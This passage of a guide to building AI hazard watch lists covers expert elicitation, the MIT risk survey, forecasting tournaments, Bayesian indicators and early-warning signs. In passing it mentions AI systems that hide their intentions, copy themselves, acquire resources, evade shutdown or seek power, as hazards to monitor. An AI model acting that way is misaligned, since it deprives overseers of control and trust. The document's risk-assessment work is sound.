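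Scans depend heavily on who takes part. Sutherland and Ockendon had particular trouble finding people with a broad grasp of new technologies, which would be a serious weakness in a scan for AI hazards. Scans also demand novelty. In the 2026 scan, the organisers marked three issues as too well known because more than 55% of participants had heard of them. That makes sense for a scan meant to surprise its readers, but a watch list also needs well-known hazards that experts still dispute, such as loss of control.

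### Merging duplicates

Sources often use different names for the same hazard, and sometimes the same name for different hazards. Slattery and colleagues found that classifications use even common terms such as "privacy" inconsistently. It is safer to compare candidate hazards by what would happen than by name. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks a risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

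Two candidate hazards belong in one entry if they involve the same steps and the same observations would show whether either was getting closer. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and a watch list should probably do the same. A test of whether a model can evade shutdown provides evidence about sudden loss of control, but little about whether people are handing over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back.

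Whoever merges candidates should keep the old names and sources, so that others can check the decision. But the number of sources is poor evidence that a hazard is real. Most documents in the MIT repository are not systematic reviews of earlier research, and a hazard listed in 20 catalogues may have come from a single essay.

### Does listing a hazard make speculation look like fact?

Some candidates will be speculative, and putting them on an official list may make them look better founded than they are. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the classic version of this complaint in *If and Then* (2007), about writing on the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement. Such writing often begins with an "if", such as a technology that lets people connect their brains to computers, and moves on to a "then", such as the unfairness of a world in which only the rich can afford the connection.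 As people discuss the unfairness, they come to expect the technology, which was only a supposition. Nordmann also thought that ethical concern is scarce, so attention to imagined technologies takes it away from real ones.

Ignoring the "if" in a conditional claim can make a harm look much more likely than it is. Suppose a harm requires five steps, each with a 70% chance of happening once the previous one has. The chance of all five is about 17%, but someone who takes the first four steps for granted will put it at 70%.

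Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that if ethicists refused to speculate, scientists would have to develop new technologies without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would be impossible. She judged questions by whether thinking about them helps to protect or promote what people value, and thought a speculative question may do that better than a current one. The biofuels episode supports her, because conservationists who stuck to existing problems had nothing ready when governments adopted the policy.

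Roache's argument about scarce concern is more convincing than Nordmann's, at least for a short list. An unlikely hazard can deserve some attention if the harm would be large enough, and a conservation scan covers 15 issues for £9,000 a year. Nordmann's complaint would be stronger against a list of 1,700 entries, each with its own owner and review meetings. But Roache's reply doesn't address the disappearing "if". A reader who has forgotten that a hazard is unlikely will not weigh it properly, however important it would be if real.

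An entry test can deal with much of this by asking four questions:

1. What is the harm, and who suffers it?
2. What steps lead to it, and which of them have already happened, which have tests or simulations shown to be possible, and which are guesses?
3. What could someone observe before the next few reviews that would make the hazard less believable?
4. Do existing safeguards, or another entry, already cover it?

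The second question keeps guesses labelled as guesses, so readers can see that the hazard depends on them. The third excludes claims that no evidence could disprove. The test does not ask for a probability, because that would exclude many of the hazards a watch list is meant to track. It can also be less strict than the tests for hazards that lead to safeguards, such as OpenAI's five criteria for the risks it tracks most closely.

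Mirror life, one of the 15 issues in the 2026 conservation scan, would pass. Mirror cells would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, and they might evade immune systems and existing drugs. Sutherland and colleagues report that scientists have made mirror versions of some proteins and RNA, but nobody has made the mirror machinery a cell needs to copy itself. The entry is speculative, but readers can see where the speculation begins. "AI could destabilise society" would fail the first question, and its author would have to name a particular harm before resubmitting it.

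The test will exclude some real hazards because they fail the third question. An AI system that could hide its intentions perfectly, for example, would leave nothing to observe. Such candidates are better left to researchers, who can look for an indicator, than put on a list whose owner could only repeat the previous review each time. Nordmann might still object that the researchers should spend their time elsewhere, and for some candidates he would be right.

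### A complete entry

Harms from many interacting AI agents are a good example because they are easy to describe vaguely. Chin notes that such a harm may be impossible to trace to any one agent, and suggests that a minor disruption in a tightly run supply chain could quickly cause failures throughout it. The entry below turns this general worry into something an imaginary health ministry could monitor. Its details about the country's hospitals are invented.

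| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | AI purchasing agents turn a small medicine shortage into a large one |
| Harm | Patients at some hospitals go without a medicine for days or weeks, although the country has enough |
| Scope | Hospital medicines in one country over the next five years |
| Assumption | Hospitals will give agents more freedom to place orders |
| How the ministry found it | A catalogue entry on multi-agent risks, which a workshop of pharmacists made more specific |
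| Causal path | (1) Hospitals let agents order without a person's approval: already happening at a few. (2) Most agents run on the same few models and react alike: a guess. (3) A factory announces a short delay and the agents all order extra: seen in one simulation. (4) Suppliers' agents mistake the extra orders for real need and ration stock, which prompts more orders: a guess. (5) Hospitals that ordered late run out: already happens in ordinary shortages |
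| Strongest case for | People hoard in shortages too, but agents could do it in minutes. In May 2010 automated trading helped to drive US share prices sharply down and back up within about half an hour |
| Strongest case against | Agents may panic less than people do, and wholesalers can limit the size of orders. Most hospitals still require a person to approve large ones |
| Main dispute | Likelihood, especially of steps 2 and 4 |
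| Owner | The ministry's head of medicines supply, by name |
| Indicators that would raise belief | A growing share of orders without human approval; a growing share of agents on the three most common models; larger jumps in orders after announced delays |
| Indicator that would lower belief | In simulated shortages twice a year, the agents' total orders stay within 10% of what patients need |
| Trigger for an early review | Orders for any medicine double within a week of a delay that affects less than 5% of supply |
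| Next review | 1 June 2027 |
| Version | 1, December 2026 |

Someone who doubts the hazard should write the case against it, since believers tend to give weak versions of the other side's arguments. The two cases here disagree about whether agents hoard more than people do, which the ministry can check. If agents in the simulations keep hoarding no more than people do, the ministry will have a reason to lower its rating or drop the entry.

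An incident collection might never reveal this hazard, even after it had caused harm. Each hospital would report its own shortage and blame the factory, and nobody would have a reason to compare the agents' orders. The ministry can make that comparison only if it starts recording orders before a shortage.

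## Rating a hazard when experts disagree

The health ministry's entry on purchasing agents still lacks a rating. To compare this hazard with others, the ministry needs estimates of how likely and how severe the harm is, but the pharmacists and engineers it consults may give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. If the ministry reports only the average, readers can't tell whether the experts agreed.

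### The Delphi method

When experts rate a hazard together in a room, the views of the most senior and talkative tend to prevail. In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation kept their experts apart. They asked seven people how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after several rounds of questionnaires they ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody ever found out which answer was right, so it is unknown whether the answers became more accurate as they converged.

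In a Delphi study, the organisers first write the question and the rating scale and test both on a few people. In the first round, each expert answers privately and gives reasons. The organisers then remove the names and send everyone all the answers and reasons. In the second round, the experts read these and may change their own answers. A third round repeats the second.

Some disagreement disappears during the rating process because experts had understood the question differently, but the rest should remain. Experts can also move towards the middle of the group's answers because they can see where it is, or drop out because they are tired of being outnumbered, so organisers should report how many people left and how far the answers moved.

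### The MIT study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues' study of AI risks followed this pattern in late 2025. The team found experts through a database, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Each expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research. Of the 826 people it invited from the database or through referrals, 163 completed the survey. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the full panel of 272 included risk managers from financial firms and staff of the Korean and British AI safety institutes. Members came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked at a leading AI company.

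The three rounds took place in September, October and November, and 214 people completed all of them. Between rounds the panellists saw charts of everyone's ratings, the anonymous comments, and a summary of the comments. The later forms came with each person's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated AI's lack of transparency and 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told them to use the highest level.

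They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed that companies and governments would add no new precautions against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumed that they would make cost-effective efforts. The team kept the second description short on purpose, so panellists probably had different policies in mind. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
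|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The order of these five means very little, since their severity scores are almost identical. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* defines the score as the average severity level, from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability of each level. A risk certain to do "substantial" harm would score 3. So would one with an even chance of doing negligible or catastrophic harm, though an organisation would want to treat the two very differently.

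Two more risks, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), stayed above 10% with mitigations. But only 34 people rated environmental harm, so two of them could have brought its figure down to 10% by each lowering their answer by 34 points.

The intervals in the table show how precisely the team knows the panel's average, but individual opinions varied much more widely. About 120 people rated dangerous capabilities, and the interval implies that their answers had a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of roughly 25 percentage points. Since no answer could be below zero, many must have been low and some very high, so the typical panellist very probably gave less than the 21.5% average.

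Press coverage of the figure left out the spread. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with the experts as a group giving a "one-in-five chance" that AI would become dangerously good at weapons or do harm on a scale of millions of deaths, and it included no range. Further down, the article gave the survey's definition of a catastrophe, which also included a $100 billion loss with no deaths. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, was more modest in an interview with Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, saying the team was only reporting what experts think deserves attention now.

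### What a low rank means

Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when panellists picked the three risks that worried them most. Even panellists with no expertise in overreliance could answer the second question, and the severity scale may also miss part of what bothers people about overreliance. AI welfare also scored low, but the team left it out of its charts because of the framing problem described earlier.

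Even with pragmatic mitigations, the panel's average chance of catastrophe by 2030 was above 5% for each of the 24 risks, or at least about 1% a year. If these estimates are right, none of the risks is low in absolute terms. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures, because the risks overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 12%, the highest single figure, if the risks overlapped completely, and over 70% if they were independent.

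There are good reasons not to take these estimates so literally. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who have to divide points among several boxes tend to put some in each. A few high answers can also pull an average up a long way. And the financial threshold of $100 billion is lower than it sounds, at about $12 for each person alive. One panellist doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. At $20 billion a year, the total would reach the threshold in five years without any single catastrophe.

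It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would add. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* announced the results, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked whether the probabilities would change much if the questions covered all sources of risk. If they wouldn't, AI may merely have become associated with existing dangers. One panellist had a similar worry about a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. The formula overestimates function in some groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die. The panellist asked whether to count all of those deaths or only those that the most plausible alternative would have avoided.

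An organisation can use a low rank to decide which hazards to look at later, but not to conclude that any of them is safe to forget. Whoever labels a hazard low priority should write down the reason, because the label needs review when the reason stops being true. A ministry that leaves a hazard alone because another agency is dealing with it should check each year that the agency still is. A ministry that does so because nothing affordable would help should reconsider if an affordable safeguard becomes available. The MIT ranking can't support this last reason, because the panel judged how dangerous each risk was, not whether anything would work against it.

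### What an average hides

Suppose two groups of ten experts estimate the chance that a hazard is real. In the first group everyone says 5%. In the second, nine people say 0.1% and one says 49.1%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5% | 5% |
| Median (the middle answer) | 5% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten answers multiplied together) | 5% | about 0.19% |

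In the earlier worked example, the hazard would cost 1,000, and watching it was cheapest if its probability was between about 1.5% and 13.6%. With those costs, nine experts in the second group would ignore the hazard based on their own estimates, and the tenth would act at once. An organisation that used the group's mean estimate would watch the hazard, which none of the ten would do.

That may still be a sensible choice. If the organisation gives each expert an equal chance of being right, the mean leads to the correct expected cost, which is 32.1 for watching. But it would do better with a study that settled who is right. Nine times out of ten it would then ignore the hazard, at an expected cost of 1, and one time in ten it would act, at an expected cost of 109.1. The average is about 11.8, so the study would be worth paying up to 20 for. For the first group, which has the same mean, such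 a study would be worth nothing because everyone agrees.

The mean is the right summary for spending decisions, where a small chance of a huge loss should count. The median shows what a typical expert thinks and suits a first sort of a long list, as in the conservation scans. The median alone is a bad summary for a watch list, which exists partly to track hazards that most experts doubt.

Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean, or a version of it that uses odds, for combining estimates that differ by factors of ten or a hundred into one best guess. Its weakness is the opposite of the mean's, since a single extreme sceptic can lower it a lot. If one person in the first group switched from 5% to 0.0001%, the mean would fall only to 4.5%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 1.7%.

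A summary of the ratings doesn't show why the tenth expert said 49.1%. She may know about an unpublished experiment, or she may have read the question differently. One of the MIT panellists thought that dangerous AI capabilities had already done severe harm, reasoning that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 extra casualties in the war in Ukraine. Another panellist who took the question to be about future models could give a much lower rating without disputing any of this. Organisers who have each expert's reasons can correct a misreading or learn what the expert knows. The record should therefore include the range of answers and the minority's case, preferably in the minority's own words.

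### Forecasters and AI experts

Experts can also keep disagreeing after they understand each other. The best-known attempt to resolve disagreements over AI risk through argument is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

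From June to October the participants made forecasts alone, then in teams drawn from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers could not score forecasts about 2100 in time to pay participants for them, so they rewarded accuracy on near-term questions and, on distant ones, success at predicting other participants' answers.

At the end of the forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Months of debate had barely narrowed the gap. People who cite the tournament can unintentionally hide this disagreement. Saeri and colleagues, for example, cite it for an extinction risk of roughly 3% and leave out the superforecasters' figure,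 which is about an eighth of that.

In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They spent eight weeks discussing the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and finished with medians of 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. But both groups expected very powerful AI this century, and even the sceptics put the chance of a terrible outcome over the next thousand years at around 30%. Much of the argument was about how fast things would go wrong, which can't be inferred from the two medians. The project also looked, with modest success, for nearer-term questions whose answers might bring the two sides together.

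Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, built a method of expert elicitation that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. The tournament offered a chance to weigh the two groups in a similar way, but when the institute checked the near-term forecasts in 2025, experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, and people's accuracy had no clear link to their views on long-run risk.

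Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the AI experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. This is some reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figures for AI risk, but not a strong one, because someone can be wrong about how fast AI improves and right about how much harm it does.

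In the institute's 2025 study of biological risk, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if safeguards were also in place. This is a better way to ask because it separates the risk AI adds from the risk that already existed, which Grilo complained the MIT survey did not do. Most of the experts thought models would reach this level after 2030. Tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in April 2025, so the experts' ratings needed updating as soon as they had given them. The institute now surveys more than 300 experts every month, which should catch outdated ratings sooner.

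### Evidence, agreement and likelihood

For some hazards there is too little evidence for any probability to mean much. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, handles this by rating confidence and likelihood separately. Under guidance from 2010, it grades the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. It combines the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. It adds a likelihood only where the evidence allows, using words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

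Confidence and likelihood are easy to mix up. Anyone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but an expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% may have hardly any confidence in that figure.

The IPCC gives its probability terms fixed meanings because people interpret such words very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The IPCC's definitions only partly solve the problem. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the definitions specify, and interpreted them more accurately when the numbers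 appeared beside the words.

These scales would separate hazards that a single score lumps together. AI-assisted cyberattacks would be rated "robust evidence, high agreement", and loss of control "limited evidence, low agreement". The ministry's purchasing agents would be rated "limited evidence", since the ministry has only one simulation and the practice of a few hospitals to draw on. The ministry would do best to leave the likelihood blank until it has run its own simulations.

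The IPCC's guidance also tells authors to present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and to explain why they are including them. A watch list consists almost entirely of such findings. For most entries, the causal path and the arguments for and against will be more informative than the rating.

### Are the numbers worth having?

Narayanan and Kapoor would leave the likelihood blank for much longer. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they make the earlier objection that AI catastrophes have neither a record nor a precise model, and add that nobody can tell who is good at forecasting rare events. One forecaster might give each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, and another might give each 0.1%. Even if the first is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, so 100 results may not show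 which forecaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave for their figures and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, which they consider too weak a basis for restricting what people may do.

The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. A ministry that spends nothing on a hazard is acting as if the risk were small, and writing down a figure would let others see and challenge that assumption. The blogger Scott Alexander had made the general case earlier that year in his post *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argued that numbers convey distinctions that a word like "unlikely" can't, and that some people who use them are right about as often as they predict. But that record comes from questions that resolve within a few years, so it gives little support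 to estimates of extinction by 2100.

The reply is good enough for a watch list. An organisation deciding which of 30 hazards to review first needs only rough comparisons by the same people on the same scale, and a mistake wastes some staff time. But a government can't ban the release of a model on the basis of a probability that ranges from 0.12% to 20% depending on which group it asks. It would need evidence that the sceptics could check for themselves, such as a test result.

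The objection is also weaker for more ordinary harms. Banks can count their fraud losses, and in late 2030 somebody could compare part of the MIT panel's forecasts with what happened, though people would first have to agree on which losses AI had caused.

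## Choosing what to measure

A rating shows what experts believed when they gave it, so the hazard's owner needs indicators to keep it current. A good indicator is much more likely to appear if the hazard is real than if it isn't.

### How far one sighting should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory from the 18th century, gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A belief of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is:

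odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the indicator if the hazard is real, divided by the chance of seeing it if it isn't. Suppose the health ministry thinks there is a 2% chance that purchasing agents will turn small medicine shortages into large ones. Its indicator is a sharp jump in orders after a supplier announces a delay. It expects to see this in 60% of reviews if the hazard is real and in 5% if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 12. One sighting raises the odds from 1:49 to 12:49, or about 20%. A second, independent sighting multiplies the odds by 12 again, to 144:49, or about 75%.

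A review that finds no jump is also evidence, so owners should record it as carefully as an alarm. The ministry would see no jump 40% of the time if the hazard is real and 95% of the time if it isn't, so one such review lowers its belief in the hazard from 2% to just under 1%.

An indicator that nearly always appears when the hazard is real may still be useless if it usually appears when the hazard isn't real too. The number of hospitals using AI would probably rise whether or not the agents were dangerous. If the chance of a rise were 95% with dangerous agents and 80% with safe ones, seeing a rise would increase a 2% estimate of the probability that they are dangerous to only about 2.4%.

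A second indicator adds less evidence when the same cause can set off both. Suppose the ministry also watches for wholesalers running low on stock. A bad flu season would make hospitals order more and would empty the wholesalers' shelves, with or without AI. If the hazard isn't real, the second indicator might appear 40% of the time once the first has appeared, instead of 5%. It would then multiply the odds by only 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), and seeing both indicators would raise belief in the hazard to about 27% instead of 75%.

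The 60% and the 5% are both judgements, but the 5% is easier to check because the ministry can look up how often orders jumped before hospitals used agents. If that false-alarm rate turns out to be 15%, a single sighting raises belief to under 8%. The 60% remains a guess until somebody has seen the hazard or simulated it well.

### The cost of a long list

A longer watch list produces more false alarms. Suppose a list contains 20 hazards, none of them real, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at every review. The chance of a review with no false alarms is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. With four reviews a year, the chance of a year without a false alarm is under 2%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may stop taking new alarms seriously.

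One remedy is to act only when two independent indicators appear together. Each unreal hazard then has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm in a review drops to about 5%. But the chance of catching a real hazard in that review also drops, from 60% to 36%. This is a reasonable trade for a harm that builds slowly, since a sign that the owner misses in March will probably still be there in June. For a fast or irreversible harm, it is better to accept the false alarms and keep the first response small, such as a few days of checking.

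### Questions that divide the camps

The right indicator can also show which of two camps of experts is closer to the truth. Forecasters call a question a "crux" if its answer would change someone's mind. A crux can bring two camps together only if they expect different answers but agree on what each answer would mean.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give an idealised example in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI transformed economic growth by 2030, and under 1% if it didn't. They disagree about extinction only because they disagree about growth, so by 2030 they will almost agree about extinction.

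The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project with 11 worried and 11 sceptical participants was largely a search for questions like this. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts on AI or related risks. The worried participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people around it. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour.

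For each question, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their belief in an AI catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The researchers worked out the belief if it didn't, because the beliefs someone might hold later must average out to the belief they hold now. These are the median answers for six of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: chance of event | Belief in catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Belief in catastrophe if it happens / if not |
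|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
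| The US government requires tests before release | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The groups disagreed sharply about whether the United States would require testing, but learning the answer would not change how likely the typical member of either group thought a catastrophe was. Impressive achievements can be just as uninformative. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which both groups thought unlikely by 2030, but by their own figures this should barely have changed their minds about catastrophe.

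Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by its "value of information", meaning how much the answer could be expected to change one person's belief. They expressed this as a percentage of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. Each group's highest-scoring question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group's question was about alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and it scored 2.4%. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters and scored 1.2%. The groups' other top questions had little in common. The worried group's were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

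A second score, the "value of discrimination", measured how far an answer would narrow the gap between two people. The question about copying and evading shutdown scored best. The researchers expected METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group to answer it. The question ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a worried participant and a sceptic. For the typical pair, the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

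Even that small convergence depends mostly on negative findings. In the typical pair, a negative finding would narrow the gap to about 19 points, while a positive one would widen it to about 30, because the worried participant would become much more worried and the sceptic would hardly move. A watch list's owner should therefore publish negative results and be prepared for a positive one to increase disagreement.

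The questions may have explained so little because 2030 is early in an argument about 2100, or because the participants missed better questions. The participants also never gave forecasts for several events happening together, which might change people's forecasts more than any one event would. And sceptics have little room to move on average. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%.

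Conflicting values seem a less likely reason for the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI made on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, found that the two sides differed mainly over causes and predictions. If experts differ in the same way, measurements could in principle help, but podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts.

Low-scoring questions can still make good triggers. The sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The question scored badly because they gave this a chance of only about 0.2%. Measuring it every month would be wasteful, but recording it as a trigger takes almost no effort.

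### Turning a worry into a question

The institute's other study, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), looked at how to produce such questions from interviews. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening.

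Most of the answers were too vague to check, so a team of writers turned them into 75 questions with definite conditions. They drafted several versions of each question and imagined cases in which the answer would be "yes" although nothing worrying had happened, or "no" although something had. One question addresses the worry that AI systems might take over administrative decisions and shut people out of ordinary life. Its final version lists five ways this could happen by 2030, any of which would make the answer "yes". In one, AI systems freeze assets for over a year, affecting at least 1% of a country's population or 0.5% of its economic output. In another, they prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

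Eight superforecasters gave quick forecasts on all the questions, and then longer ones on a shortlist. These were their highest-scoring questions, with the best of the popular questions from public forecasting sites for comparison:

| Question | Share of maximum value of information |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.3% |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, money, housing or work | 3.6% |
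| Deep learning (the technique behind current AI) earns very large revenues | 1.7% |
| Developers try to disable an AI system that has sought power | 1.6% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.4% |
| Best popular question: an effort to align superintelligent AI succeeds | 0.3% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. That is encouraging, but the popular questions were a weak comparison, because the sites' users choose what interests them and aren't looking for clues about extinction. The sample was also tiny, and all eight superforecasters had taken part in the adversarial project, so the two studies are not independent. The question about people being shut out of ordinary life also ranked first for 2030 with a separate group of 11 experts, but McCaslin and colleagues note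 that this ranking owed much to one strongly positive opinion. For every question, at least one person would have learned little or nothing from the answer.

Interviewing more than 20 experts and writing 75 questions is too much work for most organisations. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that produce one or two questions each. An organisation can also borrow their questions. The forecasting site Metaculus has hosted four of the most informative ones since August 2024.

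A more serious limitation is that the top two questions are about harms that have already happened, and a watch list needs earlier signs.

### Signs that come early

Miners once took canaries underground because bad air affected the birds before it affected people. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a way to find similar early signs for AI. It has three steps:

1. Ask experts which milestones lie on the way to the event.
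2. Have them draw a map with an arrow from each milestone to those it makes possible.
3. Pick out milestones with many outgoing arrows, and bottlenecks that everything beyond them depends on.

The first step works best if people answer questions about their own work. A machine-learning researcher knows where today's methods fail, but has no special knowledge of the path to human-level AI. The organisers can turn each of those failures into a milestone.

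One of the paper's examples is the manipulation of voters. Cremer and Whittlestone would first interview people who run online influence campaigns about what holds them back. They might say that targets leave a conversation when they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the abilities that a more convincing bot needs, and an ability that makes many others possible would be the canary. Chatbots have since become fluent enough to remove much of that obstacle. Their fluency doesn't show that anyone has swung an election, though, so an owner who had been tracking fluency would now need an indicator closer to that outcome.

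Their other example maps the route to AI that matches an average adult at economically useful work. It draws on interviews with 25 experts and yields three candidate canaries. One is flexible memory, which might enable AI to keep learning. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map's arrows themselves, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

The same approach would help the ministry choose between its indicators. Every other step toward a medicine shortage depends on hospitals letting agents order without a person's approval, so that step is a bottleneck. Hospitals that allow this are also easy to count, and the change would probably come months or years before a shortage. A jump in orders is stronger evidence, but by then the ministry might have only days to respond.

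Cremer and Whittlestone prefer a low threshold for calling something a canary, because missing a major change would be worse than watching a few irrelevant milestones. That makes sense for a single hazard, but across a list of 20 it would produce frequent false alarms. They also acknowledge that some canaries may give too little warning if one breakthrough quickly leads to the next, and that a good map of milestones could help developers reach them faster.

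### Counting complaints

When a hazard has started to cause harm, the evidence may be scattered through thousands of user reports. Drug regulators deal with this by checking whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed the method with British reports of suspected side effects. The European Medicines Agency later built it into the European Union's database.

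The same calculation would work for AI products. Suppose a regulator collects complaints about AI assistants, and some describe an assistant advising a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The figures are invented:

| | Reports of this harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product X | 12 (a) | 388 (b) | 400 |
| All other products | 30 (c) | 5,970 (d) | 6,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is:

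PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

The harm makes up 3% of reports about Product X and 0.5% of reports about the other products, a ratio of 6. Because there are so few cases, this ratio is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.1 to 11.6.

*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses a common set of conditions for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, an interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared score of at least 4. The chi-squared score measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce. Product X meets all four conditions, with a chi-squared score of about 36.

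A regulator that compared 50 products on 40 kinds of harm would make 2,000 comparisons, and some would look alarming by chance. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics, therefore uses a correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. The correction is meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results below 5%.

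A signal in drug safety means only that a drug may be causing a harm and that someone should investigate. Reporting habits can create or hide a signal. If a news story prompts 12 more users of Product X to report old cases of the same harm, the ratio almost doubles, to about 11.7, though the product hasn't changed. If instead 1,200 users complain about a price rise, the 12 cases become a much smaller share of the product's reports, so the ratio falls to 1.5 and the signal disappears.

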